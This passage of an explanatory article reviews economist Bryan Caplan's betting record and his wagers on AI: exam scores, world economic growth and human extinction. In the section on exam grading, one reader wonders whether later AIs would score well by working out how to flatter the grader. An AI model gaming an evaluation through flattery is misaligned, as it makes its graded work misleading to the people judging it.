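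In August 2020, after his 21st win, Caplan wrote on Econlib that a consistent run of wins is "almost all signal". In the next paragraph he admitted that he had not foreseen the pandemic, the global shutdown, or the stock market's recovery. None of these counted against his record, because he had not bet on them. He did bet against a dramatic change in AI, doubting that the technology would be an exception to the usual overpromising, and he has since said that he will probably lose.

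Trump's rise in 2016 was a dramatic change, and Caplan won several bets during it. But he bet against Cruz and Clinton, not on Trump. An Econlib reader concluded that these wins were no evidence that he foresaw Trump's victory.

Still, several of Caplan's bets were uncertain at the time, so it is too simple to explain his record by saying he only bets on sure things. Sumner thought Caplan might have lost the petrol bet without the fracking boom, and the Clinton bet if a few votes had switched in the Rust Belt. Quiggin was ahead after the first year of the unemployment bet, Caplan expected to lose the EU bet after the referendum, and the market odds of Trump finishing his term were once only even. If Caplan had a two-thirds chance of winning each of these five bets, he had only a 13% chance of winning them all.

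One reader argued that 14 wins on a single subject would be much more impressive than one win on each of 14, because expertise is specialised. Repeated wins on one subject, such as petrol, would be a better reason to trust Caplan on that subject, but wins on many subjects are better evidence that his general method works, at least in ordinary times. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned the other commenters against being too clever to see the obvious point that Caplan wins a lot of bets and that this means something important.

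### Outside forecasts of his pending bets

Caplan's record lacks probabilities, but other people have estimated them for his pending bets. In March 2024 Metaculus opened nine questions on these bets, the last of which runs to the end of 2045. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, copied some of the questions. The table gives forecasts for six of the bets. The Metaculus forecasts date from about the end of 2024 and the Manifold forecasts from 2025.

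| What Caplan bet | Chance that he wins | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 26.6% of Americans aged 18–24 will be in four-year colleges in 2025 | 95% | Metaculus |
| India's fertility rate will average below 2.0 in 2032–33 | 93% | Manifold |
| No European country that was not communist in 1988 will have a civil war by 2046 | 86% | Metaculus |
| Gross world product will not jump more than 30% above its previous peak in any year before 2043 | 84% | Metaculus |
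| George Mason University will not mistreat him through 2030 | 75% | Metaculus |
| The climate bet | 5% | Manifold |

Without the climate bet, the average is about 87%. If the settled bets had been equally safe, Caplan would have had about a 4% chance of winning all 23. The forecasts suggest that he makes bets he is very likely to win, but he also needed some luck to win them all. This is a rough check, because only a few dozen people answered each Metaculus question and they could see that he had never lost.

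The civil war bet shows again why a likely win is not always a good bet. Caplan's opponent paid him a sum in 2015, and he must pay back eleven times as much if a war kills 10,000 people or more. He is risking ten times what he could win, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, before counting any interest he earns on the money. The forecasters gave him an 86% chance, even after nine years without such a war.

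In November 2020 Metaculus had also posted the question *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020). The median answer in one set of 34 forecasts was January 2025, and those forecasters gave him about a 10% chance of getting through 2029 without announcing a loss. Caplan himself had written on Econlib in January 2020 that he would "almost surely" lose eventually, because he was going to keep betting.

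## His bets on AI

### The exam bet

Caplan's first recorded loss will probably come from a bet on AI that falls due in January 2029, eleven months before his climate bet ends. In late 2022, just after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, friends sent Caplan many emails praising it, and Tabarrok told him that existing AIs could already beat most of their economics students. The bet began when Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm from his labour economics class. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, which was even worse than he had expected.

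In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, reproduces the exchange that followed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared ChatGPT to a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan granted that a D was impressive "in some sense" but couldn't get excited about it. This reaction surprised Barnett, because ten years earlier the best programs usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an exam question. He offered Caplan a bet on how AI would do in the coming years.

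Caplan accepted the bet because of base rates. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he thought enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. A reader replied that someone who reasons this way will always predict "no", will be right 95% of the time and will miss every technology that transforms the world. Another problem was that Caplan's base rate was about whether technologies live up to their promoters' claims, while the bet was about test scores, which had been rising fast.

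Under the terms, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029, and will grade the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six. Otherwise Caplan wins $500. The AI may take each exam only once. If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace that exam with an older one. Barnett handed over his $500 at the start.

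OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a reader named Collin Gray gave it the same midterm. Caplan gave its answers 73 out of 100 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. The cutoff for an A was 60, and 73 would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. GPT-4 got full marks for explaining what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued. It got 3 out of 10 on a question about whether licensing car mechanics raises their wages, where Caplan thought it had failed to apply basic supply and demand. Barnett graded a separate attempt himself and gave it 66, also an A.

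Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. With an even chance of an A on each of six independent exams, the AI would get five or more A's 7 times in 64, or 11% of the time, so Caplan was about 89% likely to win on that forecast. After seeing the new grade, he put his chance at 10–15%, which means he now expected an A on roughly nine exams in ten. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He did not concede, because he might still win by luck, and he noted that inflation was shrinking the real value of what he would have to repay.

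Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his blog post about the exam, which contained the answers. Friends assured him that it didn't, but he compared himself to doubting Thomas and checked by giving it a midterm from a class he had never taught before. In April 2023, he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

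Several readers were more interested in the grading. GPT-4 had lost five of 15 points on a question about universal basic income, partly because it didn't say that the purpose of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. One reader said this was docking points for disagreeing with Caplan's politics, and another wondered whether later AIs would do well by working out how to flatter the grader. Caplan sets the questions and marks the answers, so his grading is probably the main risk Barnett still faces.

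Caplan said in The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) that losing the bet was now "a reasonable forecast". Neither man appears to have announced a settlement or concession since then, although the terms set only a deadline for the test, so they could hold it now.

AI models have advanced enormously since GPT-4. In November 2026 Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for well over a century. In September Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, had quoted Aaronson, who had defended the D, as writing that he didn't expect anyone would ever again need him to prove a theorem. In economics, Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimated that about ten people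 with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with thirty-five when he ran it. AI has also caught up in forecasting, Caplan's own pastime. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

An undergraduate midterm is easy by comparison. For Caplan to win, a current model would have to fail to get an A on at least two of the six exams. His estimate of a 10–15% chance of winning was reasonable in March 2023 but is now much too high.

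### The growth bets

Caplan told The Guardian that GPT-4 had persuaded him that AI's economic effects would be bigger and come sooner than he had thought. But he had expected so little, he said, that the effects could be ten times as big and still not be huge. He said awesome technologies usually take a long time to change the economy, and gave the example of the telephone. The first telephones date from the 1870s, and by his account it took about 80 years to get reliable calls to Europe.

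In the summer of 2023 he bet against Barnett again. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan admitted that Barnett would probably win the exam bet and gave the terms of the new one. Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, real gross world product (the world economy's total yearly output) has exceeded its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year. Caplan would then owe him whatever $2,000 of S&P 500 shares bought on 27 July 2023 was worth. Otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan what $500 invested the same way would be worth. They used shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial after an economic explosion.

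At these 4:1 stakes, Caplan needs an 80% chance of winning to break even. Metaculus forecasters gave him an 84% chance at the end of 2024, so by their estimate the bet favored him only slightly.

Barnett argued that AI can do the work of people but doesn't have to grow up. Factories can make computer chips much faster than families can raise children, and anyone can copy software. The number of AI workers could therefore grow very quickly, and some of them would work on making AI better. Caplan answered that there are hundreds of real-world bottlenecks, and that the political ones are the worst. Builders can wait a decade for permits, and regulation has severely limited nuclear power for eighty years. He thought no AI could talk its way past the regulators, because there is a limit to how persuasive any being can be. A reader suggested that countries that allow AI might outcompete countries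 that refuse it.

The point about permits is good, but Caplan overstated how much growth Barnett needs to win the bet. He asked how GWP could "more than double in a year", when a rise of just over 30% would be enough.

His bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also covers economic collapse. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real gross world product in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation.

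Quadrupling in twenty years requires an average growth rate *g* such that

(1 + *g*)²⁰ = 4, which gives *g* ≈ 7.2% a year.

At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, GWP would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level. If growth stayed at 3% until 2034, it would have to average about 11.5% over the following decade for Karnofsky to win. He believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period. But he risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so he breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 1 in 6. He would also win if a nuclear war or a pandemic halved the world economy, since the terms don't require AI to be the cause.

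Caplan could lose either growth bet and win the other. If growth held steady at 7.2% a year, Karnofsky would win his $5,000, though growth would stay far below Barnett's 30%. If growth reached 31% in a single year and was 3% in every other year, Barnett would win, but GWP would end at only about 2.3 times its 2024 level.

Caplan judges the Karnofsky bet himself, with no outside data source. He decides whether it is "plausible" that GWP crossed either line, and he must try to count production that official statistics might miss, such as goods that autonomous AIs make in outer space for their own purposes. He remarked that he is judging his own case and that Karnofsky's trust humbled him. The word "plausible" helps Karnofsky, who doesn't have to show that his side is probably right. Still, two honest people could disagree widely about the value of factories in space that no human buys from,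 and Caplan's judgment would be final. If either man dies, no money is owed, but a backup judge still names a winner, and Tabarrok is the first backup.

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll offered the philosopher William MacAskill the same 4:1 odds for much more money, $40,000 against $10,000. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) use official statistics to determine whether, by the end of 2033, American output per person rises 15% above its previous peak within a year. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the economist Arnold Kling's version adds the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and doubles the stakes to $80,000 against $20,000.

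Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he would side with Moll.

Moll has since made a better case for slow growth than Caplan did, because he accepts that AI's abilities are exploding. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) show that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. They say this also requires automation to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people to keep spending on what it produces rather than on things that still need human workers or scarce materials. Firms need customers, and AI must speed up research without causing ruinous cyberattacks. Moll and Imas doubt that all of this will happen at once, and think growth of 4–5% a year is a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. If the whole world grew at 4.5% until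 2044, GWP would be 2.4 times its 2024 level and Caplan would win both bets.

### The extinction bets

Caplan has also bet that AI will not kill everyone. An ordinary bet would be useless to the pessimist, who could never collect. A prepaid bet solves this problem by having the optimist pay at the start, so the pessimist can spend the money in the meantime. If the world doesn't end, the pessimist pays back more than he received.

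Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had defended Caplan's record, expects AI to wipe out humanity. In January 2017 Caplan sent him $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and Caplan printed them in full in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface at the deadline, or if someone who controls an AI uses it to end the world on purpose.

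To see what Yudkowsky needs to believe, suppose that money earns 2% a year above inflation. A debt of $200 due in thirteen years is then worth 200/1.02¹³, or about $155, at the start. If the chance of doom is *q*, he has to pay it with probability 1 − *q*, so he gains on average only if

155 × (1 − *q*) < 100, which gives *q* > 35%.

Caplan doesn't read the bet this way. Since he thinks doom is fanciful, he sees himself as making a loan that doubles in real value in thirteen years, which is a return of 5.5% a year. He would regret it only if he could have earned more than that elsewhere, so he called it "primarily a bet" that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought higher rates very unlikely, but vastly more likely than the end of the world. (The two risks aren't entirely separate. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so widespread belief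 in either future should push interest rates up.)

The same reasoning shows why the 35% is a poor measure of Yudkowsky's beliefs. If he could borrow $100 at 2%, he would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing if everyone were dead. The loan would be better for him than the bet no matter how likely he thought doom was. He must have been unable to borrow at that rate, or had some reason for betting besides the money.

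Yudkowsky's only stated motive for the bet is a joke. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers that the world not be destroyed and is trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save it.

Caplan's argument against Yudkowsky is weaker than his bet. He told The Guardian that people who fear AI imagine an infinitely intelligent machine, and asked why there should be one when nothing else has ever been infinite. But to be dangerous, an AI would only need to be much more capable than the people trying to stop it.

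Nobody else took the bet for nine years. Then in 2026 Greg Colbourn, whose name Caplan spells Colburn, accepted $250 and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan would earn a real return of more than 19% a year, because the bet runs for less than four years. Colbourn can expect to gain only if he puts the chance of doom above about 46%, again assuming a 2% real interest rate. Caplan (2026) pointed out in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that a pessimist should nevertheless like the bet better than in 2017, because AI has developed faster than most people expected.

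He added that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his last years, and that anyone who took such a view seriously obviously would. This is his old claim that money exposes insincerity, but large loans can be hard to get. Banks lend against income, and Colbourn has said they turned him down because his is small and irregular, even though he has assets. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year in 2024, which is still cheaper than Caplan's terms. Credit limits therefore can't be the whole explanation. Discussing an earlier, larger bet of the same kind, Colbourn said his main aim was to show people he was serious, and that money spent on preventing doom is worth more now than later.

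A pessimist who borrows heavily is also left with the debts if he is wrong. Someone who thinks doom is 50% likely would, by his own estimate, have a 50% chance of financial ruin, and if he planned to default, he would lose his reputation as well.

Winning the bet can't improve a pessimist's reputation, because no humans would be left to credit Yudkowsky or Colbourn with being right, but losing it would be public. Even a sincere pessimist who cares about his standing therefore has a good reason to refuse, so Caplan can't infer much from the fact that only two people have accepted.

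In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) wrote that the investment advice he had heard from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely powerful before it becomes fatal, so they have been investing in its success.

### Compared with his earlier bets

| What Caplan bet | Stakes | Latest end date | Chance he needs to break even |
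|---|---|---|---|
| No AI will get A's on five of his six midterms | $500 each | January 2029 | 50% |
| GWP will not jump by more than 30% in a year | $2,000 against Barnett's $500, in shares | January 2043 | 80% |
| GWP will neither quadruple nor halve | $5,000 against Karnofsky's $1,000 | End of 2044 | 83% |
| AI will not end the world (Yudkowsky) | $100 paid, $200 returned | January 2030 | 65% |
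| AI will not end the world (Colbourn) | $250 paid, $500 returned | January 2030 | 54% |

The figures for the extinction bets are based on an assumed 2% real interest rate, and the figure for the exam bet excludes interest on Barnett's prepayment.

Caplan is betting against dramatic change in all five, as he usually does. Most of the stakes are also small, but he could lose $5,000 to Karnofsky, more than three times his total winnings from settled bets. In the growth bets he risks four or five times what he can win, which brings him closer to the danger the former hedge-fund worker warned about.

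The growth bets also last much longer. Caplan's bet on the European Union took almost twelve years, and these will take about twenty unless he loses sooner. Official figures or an election usually decided his earlier bets, but in the AI bets he grades the exams himself, subject to Tabarrok's veto, and his ruling on the size of the world economy is final.

The extinction bets differ most from the others as evidence because a win for Caplan is the only result anyone could record. Winning them would add two to his tally in 2030, but if he loses, nobody will be left to record it.
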